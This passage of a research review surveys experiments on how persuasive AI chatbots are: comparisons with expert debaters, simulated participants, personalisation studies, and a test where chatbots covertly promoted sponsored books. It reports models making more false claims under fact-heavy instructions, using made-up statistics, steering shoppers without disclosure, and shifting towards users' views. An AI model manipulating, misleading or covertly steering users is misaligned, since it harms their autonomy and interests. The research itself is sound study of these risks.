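Some studies, including the tests of MERIT, the insurance seller, avoid much of this work by asking how persuasive a message seems. But people can rate an argument highly without changing their opinion, or be persuaded by one they thought clumsy. In 151 comparisons of two messages, the one rated more persuasive was actually more effective only 58% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

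Ratings may not help anyone choose between two messages, even if, as supporters of ratings point out, people who rate a message highly also tend to be the ones it persuades. Some people rate generously and are easily persuaded by almost anything, so their ratings and attitude changes will both be high whichever message they read.

A rating can also correlate with one outcome but not another. In the first petition experiment, support for the petition changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but those conditions did not produce more signatures (−0.15).

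### Simulated people as substitutes

Finding a 1-point difference could take more than 12,500 people, so simulating the participants with language models is appealing. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as persuaders in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the person being persuaded, following a written profile. After three rounds of conversation, DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the persuader's influence on a nine-point scale.

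Letting the persuaders read the client's profile raised these scores by 18.24% on average. When DeepSeek-v3.2 was also the persuader, the average rose from 4.47 to 5.30. A profile of someone quite different raised it only to 4.56, so accurate information seems to have mattered. But the persuader read the same profile used to instruct the client how to behave, and no company has such instructions for a real person. The 18% is also a relative increase in a judge's score, so it can't be compared with percentage points of attitude change.

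Han and colleagues checked their simulation against real debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Given one debate that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, the judge scored the successful one higher 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 67% when a simulated client wrote the poster's final reply. So the judge is good at recognising a change of mind that a person has already expressed, but the simulated client is much worse at predicting one.

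In a further check, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them did the same. The influence scores for the real and simulated people correlated at about 0.45. These scores again came from the judge rather than from the people's own reports of their beliefs, and the check did not test whether reading a real person's profile helps.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used their system, PersuasionTrace, to have people rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the persuader, GPT-5. About half of the participants barely moved, finishing some 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The others moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, and finished about 44 points closer. The average across all participants, about 23 points, is therefore far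 from the average for either group.

These human results are provisional. Asking for a rating after every message may change the answers, and the groups were small. The standard text conversations had 32 participants, and the control group appears to have had only nine, based on the published totals. The researchers also recruited some groups at different times, so differences between them may reflect who took part.

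The tests of simulated people exposed a more serious fault. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that said only, in every turn, that a claim was true or false. Language models playing ordinary people changed their views more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, a simulated person's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at about 3 out of 100 after GPT-5's arguments, but jumped to 92 after the repetition. In a ranking of six persuaders, the naive one came first with one type of simulated person and second with another, ahead of several leading models. The researchers did not try it on people, but it seems very unlikely to do so well with them.

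Their alternative is a simulator that stores a probability for the claim under debate and for three or four related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. Software splits each message into separate arguments, and each argument raises or lowers the relevant probabilities. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated probabilities. With this simulator, the naive persuader came last.

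A model acting as judge scored the new simulator 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary simulations. The new simulator was barely better than the ordinary ones at reproducing participants' belief changes, with an average error of 0.143 versus 0.145. Moore and colleagues call that comparison a pilot. Their simulator also leaves out the trust that builds up in a relationship, so it can't yet replace people in a study of long-standing users.

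## How persuasive a chatbot is without knowing the person

To measure how much more influence an assistant has after a user has confided in it for two months, researchers first need to know how persuasive it is with strangers. They have tested this many times since 2024, usually by giving a model a position to argue in a conversation of about ten minutes. In the largest experiments, capable models moved political opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

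A model talking to a stranger can still respond to what the person types, but people usually type very little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the typical participant wrote 68 words in the whole conversation, while the chatbot wrote more than 600.

### What made some models more persuasive than others

The broadest evidence comes from *Levers*, in which 19 language models argued about 707 British political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through Prolific, a paid survey platform, between December 2024 and May 2025. Some people had more than one conversation, so there were over 91,000 persuasive conversations.

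In *Levers*, a conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. A nine-minute conversation probably also contains much more text than a 200-word message, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the back-and-forth. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Levers* was large enough to detect a 3-point difference easily, but smaller studies often are not.

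Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The developer had changed the later stage of training, which shapes how the model behaves in conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point opinion shift that open-source models produced without it. The effect of the smallest of these models, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Leading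 commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference. A company that logs which replies change users' minds would therefore have the main data it needs to make a chatbot more persuasive, even if it knew nothing else about those users.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The average effect was 8.3 points when researchers told models only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 when they told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, depend more on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average.

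The extra facts were less reliable. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, according to an automated checker that the researchers had tested against professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims met that standard under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

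Combining the most effective model, training and instructions would produce an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

### Against debating champions and professional canvassers

These effects are hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, then exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, all instructed to rely on information.

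Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human experts considerable help. Elite debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, and everyone else had to use the same list. The top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and most experts also earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching the AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
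|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
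| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from an analysis that pools the three experiments. In the debaters' experiment alone, the AI led by 6.0 points, which is a fairer comparison for the 4.1-point lead after coaching.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (margin of error −0.5 to +2.5).

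None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Most people held fewer than 30 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, and the statistical method pulls such estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16, so these three aren't good evidence that anyone could match the AI in text.

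The averages also don't show how many people changed sides. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

### How more words became more agreement

The AI's lead seems to begin with speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while an elite debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six or seven exchanges, the AI therefore wrote each participant about 1,900 words, which included about 37 claims that someone could fact-check. A coached debater, averaging 59 words per reply over about five exchanges, wrote fewer than 300 words.

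Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down by capping the length of its messages and delaying its replies, so that both length and timing roughly matched the debaters' averages. The AI now made about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 and a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.6. People talked with the slowed AI for as many exchanges as before, so the lost lead can't be explained by people leaving early.

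Participants' ratings changed similarly. When the AI was slower and briefer, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7 points, but people found it more human.

The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, or claim density, also predicted how persuasive it was. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words or the number of accurate claims did.

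This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because slowing the AI changed its speed, the length of its messages and the number of its claims all at once. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the slowed AI lost its whole lead over the debaters. It still made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making only four or five.

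More claims might persuade more people for several reasons, which the experiments can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. If that is why longer lists work, an assistant with two months of notes on its user might find that argument immediately and need far fewer words. If people are responding to the length of the list, the notes would add little.

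Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Long messages that arrive instantly may leave people little opportunity to think of counterarguments, though none of the experiments tested this directly.

### Voters, campaign adverts and a result that doesn't fit

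Chatbots also changed opinions about candidates, which are often firmer than opinions about policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds. In the United States, chatbots arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and chatbots arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her.

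These shifts were larger than those usually found for political advertising, but Chen and colleagues point out that the advertising figures came from earlier experiments on different people. Participants in the chatbot experiments were swayed even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) gives this knowledge as one reason the results may not carry over to real politics. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in what models know could lead them to spread more falsehoods for one side than the other, even when told to be truthful.

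Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign material more directly. In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, seven models argued about the minimum wage or about whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so the results aren't comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. On college fees, the chatbots raised that share by about 20 percentage points and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video, but a technical fault had left the video blank, so the 5.9 is an adjusted estimate from an older study. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations took longer, so a chatbot's advantage per minute of attention could be much smaller.

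The two experiments also tested the fact-heavy instruction from *Levers*, word for word in the first of them, and got a different answer. In the later experiment, in November 2025, the effects in percentage points were:

| Model | Plain instruction | Fact-heavy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

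The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error, and in the August experiment both were under 1 point. The drop for OpenAI's models is less likely to be chance, because the older GPT-4.1 had also fallen from 17.1 to 12.7. On average across all the models, the fact-heavy instruction made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes in attitude. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a state representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain instruction. But a model may make such suggestions only once the person has started to agree, so the association doesn't show that calls to action persuade people. Rebuttal was associated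 with smaller changes, perhaps because models mainly rebut people who keep objecting.

The disagreement with *Levers* may be smaller than it looks. A rating of how prominently a conversation uses sources doesn't measure how many claims it makes, and a chatbot may make plenty of arguments even under the plain instruction. Chen and colleagues also covered only two issues, while *Levers* covered 707. The volume of claims is still the best available explanation for why AI is more persuasive than humans, but telling a model to use more facts won't reliably make it more persuasive.

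### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

Until recently, researchers usually concluded that language models and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. An earlier version with a slightly different set of studies, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, put the average difference between models and people at 0.01 standard deviations, which would be 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. Individual results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or setting.

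Newer models probably explain part of the change. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Study design also matters, because a model's speed gives it no advantage when it writes only one short message.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions that had a right answer. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, tried to talk them into an answer. The partner argued for a wrong answer on about half of the questions. People working alone got 70% right. With Claude as the partner, participants got 82% right when it argued for the correct answers and 55% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had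 smaller effects, with scores of 78% and 62%.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found that it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, although it was better at misleading people. Whether a chatbot was more persuasive than humans therefore still depended on the model in 2025.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. At first, people gave the answer it argued for about 13 points more often, but the gap fell by about a point with each question. Roughly three-quarters of the loss came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers, and the decline for correct answers was small enough to be chance. After people had stayed confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. This is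 one of the few hints about how people respond to the same AI over repeated interactions, and it suggests that an AI becomes less persuasive after people catch it giving wrong advice. But an assistant that gave wrong advice half the time would not keep many users, and one that was wrong only occasionally might be much harder to catch.

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly by sounding certain, because it used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and using them was associated with greater success. In Hackenburg and colleagues' newer experiments with debaters, the AI used fewer of these words than people did, and controlling for them did not reduce its lead. A confident tone may have helped Claude in the quiz, but it doesn't explain the AI's lead in the newer experiments.

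### Donations and books

The fourth experiment with human experts measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with a chatbot about an unrelated subject, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, an approach that had worked in the earlier research on political action.

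Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude about 21 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants also rated Claude higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including some about emotions. They may have rated it higher on everything because they felt convinced overall, so the ratings don't show what made it persuasive. The canvassers were typing, and they might do better in person.

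*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* comes closer to the loan, because the chatbot was secretly working for somebody else. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed those first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. Only slightly more, 26.8%, chose one when a chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The five models tested gave similar results, so the instruction to promote mattered far more than the chat format or the choice of model.

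The chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they tended to describe the rivals flatly or attach warnings to them. This treatment of the rivals was more closely associated with a sponsored choice than praise for the sponsored book was. The chatbots had no stored profile of the shopper, but they tied the sponsored books to tastes the shopper had mentioned. Only 22% of these shoppers reported noticing any bias. In a version with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

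When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers had predicted that chatbots would increase this figure. So the chatbots changed which book people chose without making them want a book more. For the woman with the late-night question, that is roughly the difference between choosing a lender and deciding to borrow at all. The experiment suggests that an assistant could easily influence her choice of lender when she has no strong preference. It is much weaker evidence that an assistant could influence her decision to borrow, because taking a free e-book doesn't involve committing to five years of repayments.

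### How much is left after a month, and after ten

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and in the voter experiments about a third remained after more than a month. The experiments with human experts had the longest follow-up, at 5 to 10 months. Over that time the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the share of the original effect that lasted could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter.

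These figures suggest that the loss slows over time. An effect that lost 60% of what remained each month would be down to about 1% of its original size after five months. The experiments used different models and issues, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits a pattern in which most of the shift is temporary and a small part lasts.

When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers found no sign that having talked with Claude made them give more of it. But persuasion that fades can still have lasting consequences. For example, someone persuaded to sign a loan agreement still owes the money after the argument has worn off.

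Hackenburg and colleagues note that repeated conversations might sustain the effect or build on it, but their experiments did not test this.

### Strangers on both sides

Nearly all of these results come from single conversations with paid participants who had no history with the chatbot. Participants in the opinion experiments with human experts averaged about four conversations each, but they usually discussed a new issue each time. These studies are a reasonable test of a chatbot that a campaign or a shop might use, but they cannot show whether someone who has relied on an assistant for a year checks its claims less carefully or has learned to skim them.

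The topics were also mostly public issues. The woman knows far more than any model about her home, debts and partner, and a chatbot that doesn't know her would have few specific facts to offer. That could make her harder to persuade than the participants, or it could make her stored history much more useful to the persuader than personal details were in arguments about policy.

The human persuaders were strangers as well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI may not keep its lead over persuaders the listener trusts. An AI's win over a world champion debater in a text conversation about government policy is therefore weak evidence of how the assistant would do against the woman's sister.

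## Testing whether personal information strengthens the arguments

To measure what personal information adds, researchers need to compare the same chatbot with and without it. Published results seem to conflict. In one well-known experiment, GPT-4 with a few demographic facts was far more persuasive than a human opponent, but in the largest experiment, the estimated gain from personal information was less than half a point out of 100.

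### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a side at random and matched them with another participant or with GPT-4. The debates lasted about ten minutes, with an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to choose its arguments.

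Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Those who debated GPT-4 with the six facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a person who had no personal information about them (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that after debating a person, a participant has an even chance of ending up above a certain level of agreement. Even odds are 1, and odds 81.2% higher are 1.812. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

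**1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, or 64.4%**

The 81% increase in odds therefore raises the participant's chance from 50% to 64.4%, or by 14.4 percentage points. If the chance had started at 10%, the same increase in odds would raise it to only about 17%. Salvi and colleagues also describe personalised GPT-4 as more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, but that figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

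People can talk themselves into a position by defending it, and part of GPT-4's advantage may come from counteracting this. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had to argue in the debate.

The 81.2% also doesn't show how much the six facts contributed, because the opponent that produced it differed from the baseline both in being GPT-4 and in having the facts. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), and say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation adds anything.

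GPT-4 without the facts had 1.219 times the odds of a human opponent, and adding the facts multiplied those odds by 1.487, for a combined ratio of about 1.81. These point estimates suggest that the facts contributed more than the switch from a human to GPT-4, but the true effect of the facts could be anything from slightly reducing the odds to more than doubling them.

The same facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage. Their odds were 15.7% lower with the facts than without them, but the margin of error ran from −42.2% to +23.0%. They had only a few minutes to read the facts, decide how to use them and write.

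### Adverts written for a personality type

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that messages matched to people's psychological traits were more influential, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The researchers asked 120 people which advert in each pair was more effective, then measured their personalities with a questionnaire. Extraverts tended to choose the advert written for extraverts. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

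The pattern held in a second study with 471 people, but was weaker. People one standard deviation more extraverted than average favoured the matching advert by 0.40 standard deviations in the first study and 0.29 in the second. Telling participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no clear difference.

Neither study included an advert written for everyone. An extravert who prefers the lively advert to the quiet one may be rejecting a bad match, and might have liked a general advert as much as the lively one. The studies also measured which advert people judged more effective, and such judgements are poor predictors of which message changes more minds.

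*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by humans. When both were tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism, 400 participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time. In a second experiment, the adverts used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, without any tailoring, and 800 participants chose the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. The AI therefore had a clear advantage only when the adverts weren't tailored to personality. That is suggestive, but the second experiment also used images, and neither experiment compared tailored AI adverts with untailored ones, so the results provide very little evidence about whether tailoring works.

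### Where the gain almost disappears

Hackenburg and colleagues made the direct comparison in the *Levers* experiments, using three methods of personalisation:

- They added two things to the model's instructions: the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant.
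- They gave personal information to the model that chose the most persuasive of several draft replies.

The second and third methods used the rating, the explanation and nine other items, including the person's age, party, trust in AI and how important they considered the issue. Across all methods and experiments, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points, so personal information accounted for perhaps a twentieth of the effect. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation did.

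Argyle and colleagues tested single messages on 3,681 Americans in May 2024, in one experiment on immigration and another on controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 wrote a generic message for some participants and a tailored one for others, based on their answers to questions about age, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, home city and politics. It was told not to mention these details openly. The average effects of the different kinds of persuasion were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the tailored messages had no clear advantage over the generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 to 2 points, so they are good evidence against a large gain from tailoring but could easily have missed one the size of the *Levers* result.

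These experiments don't show what tailoring adds to a conversation, because GPT-4 had the participants' background information in both persuasive conversations tested. Argyle and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which likewise found little gain from tailoring political messages.

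GPT-4 may not have made much use of the personal information. Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise the core argument of each message in a sentence, and the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the six facts, but they suspect that the facts changed which points it raised. If so, that could explain why their estimate is higher.

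### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different things. The 81.2% from Salvi and colleagues compares personalised GPT-4 with a human, while the 0.43 points from *Levers* compares personalised models with the same models without the data. The corrected 48.7% is the right figure to compare with the *Levers* result. Its margin of error is wide enough to include a gain as small as the one in *Levers*, which corresponds to roughly 4% higher odds on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

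*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points to a similar problem in the voter experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three of the experiments, every persuasive chatbot adapted its answers to participants' stated political preferences. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

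Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, so they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points on a typical scale from 0 to 100.

The gain in *Levers* may have been so small because people don't differ much in which arguments persuade them. Sample size doesn't explain it. In an invented example, a campaign has two arguments for a new tax. Argument A moves parents 10 points and everyone else 8, while argument B moves parents 7 and everyone else 9. If half of the audience are parents, giving everyone argument A produces an average shift of 9 points. Giving parents A and everyone else B produces 9.5, so perfect knowledge of who is a parent adds only half a point. If the campaign has to guess who is a parent and is right 75% of the time, the gain disappears. If its guesses are less accurate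 than that, giving everyone A works better.

In a conversation with dozens of claims, a chatbot may not need to choose between A and B, because it can use both arguments and see which one the person responds to. This fits the *Levers* result. It may also help explain the higher estimate from Salvi and colleagues, who told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, picking the right point could matter more. But tailoring didn't clearly help the single messages in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, even though GPT-4 had no chance to learn from replies to them.

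Demographic facts may also be too crude. A debater's age, job status and party are poor guides to which argument would change her mind on school uniforms. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Teeny and Matz, who argue that tailoring to a trait shouldn't work on people who don't consider it important, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. That seems reasonable, but it can't fully explain *Levers*, where the models had each person's own explanation of their view on the issue under discussion. Perhaps the chatbots that weren't given this explanation soon got much the same information from participants' first few messages.

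### Two experiments closer to a personal assistant

Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, gave GPT-4o a much fuller picture of the person. They recruited 266 Americans, and those in the two chatbot groups debated one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes while it opposed their view. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. For one of the chatbot groups, GPT-4o also had:

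- demographic details and a one-sentence self-portrait
- scores for openness to change and need for closure, meaning a desire for definite answers
- the person's views on AI and on related social questions
- their initial opinion, how confident they were in it, and their reasons

Jiang and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that personalisation amplified shifts in both the person's and the chatbot's opinions. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.93 points with the personalised chatbot, 0.87 with the standard one and 0.75 in the control group. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the control group, and the two chatbot groups differed from each other by only 0.06 points. The measure also ignores direction, so someone who moved a point away from the chatbot's view counts the same as someone who moved a point towards it.

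Six participants in the personalised group moved far enough to switch to the chatbot's side, compared with one in the standard group. These numbers are too small to justify much more than running a bigger experiment.

GPT-4o changed its position more than the participants did, mostly by moving towards theirs. Its final rating of the topic had shifted by an average of 1.48 points with the personal information and 1.19 without it. Both shifts were clearly larger than zero, but judging from the published averages and spreads, the difference between them could be chance. If the difference is real, the personal information made GPT-4o move further towards people's positions. An assistant with personal information about the woman would then be worse at talking her out of the loan if she already wanted it, and more likely to encourage her to take it.

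The experiment by Yazan and colleagues is closer to everyday use, because participants asked about an unfamiliar subject. The researchers recruited 407 people in the UK, who read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had overestimated the risks.

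The assistant drew on the same prepared arguments for everyone, but the researchers varied how it presented them. For some participants, it told them it would base its explanations on their background, then used analogies from their job, field of study or hobbies. For others, it added greetings, praise and emojis. A third group got both treatments, and a fourth got neither.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Using the person's background reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100 (margin of error roughly 0.6 to 13.6), and warmth reduced it by about the same amount. The assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither approach, alone or combined, had a detectable effect on the decision about the budget. In all four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after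 the conversation. Every participant talked with an assistant, though, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their decision without one.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds might have backfired by diluting the argument, since they made answers about 21 words longer without saying anything about the budget. The references may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. The researchers didn't test these explanations, and with about 100 people in each group, the size of the loss is very uncertain. An assistant with stored notes about someone could also use them without saying so.

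*Tailored Truths* (2025), another small piece of evidence, reports that a personalised debating chatbot was less persuasive than written arguments people simply read. The most persuasive chatbot combined personalisation with made-up statistics. Personal details may therefore work better with apparent evidence than alone, but the made-up statistics could also explain this result by themselves.

### Character, familiar terms and actual circumstances

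A chatbot can use what it knows about someone in quite different ways, and research on "personalisation" often groups them together.

An assistant can fit its argument to the person's character. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write climate appeals for people with different moral values. The appeal for people who value loyalty was about standing up for the places they love, and the one for people who value fairness was about the communities that suffer most. For the loan, an assistant might describe the flat as an adventure if the woman likes novelty, or as somewhere safe if she worries a lot.

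It can also put the argument in familiar terms, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualisation. For example, the assistant might use an analogy from the woman's job to explain how interest builds up. The analogy may help her understand, but it gives her no new reason for or against borrowing.

Finally, the assistant can use her circumstances as reasons. She already owes money on two credit cards, so she may not be able to afford another £79 a month. The personal information is part of this argument, and changing it could change the right answer.

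The experiments mostly tested the first two uses, along with general demographic tailoring. Most also concerned public policy, where a participant's circumstances often have little bearing on the answer, as with credit card debt and school uniforms. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed with AI advice more often, in two of three tasks, when the explanations were fitted to their own decision criteria. They also cite work in which people relied less on a model that imitated the way their social group speaks. Both findings fit the idea that personal information helps more when it changes a model's reasons rather than its style.

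| Experiment | What the model had to work with | Was there a version without it? | What the researchers measured |
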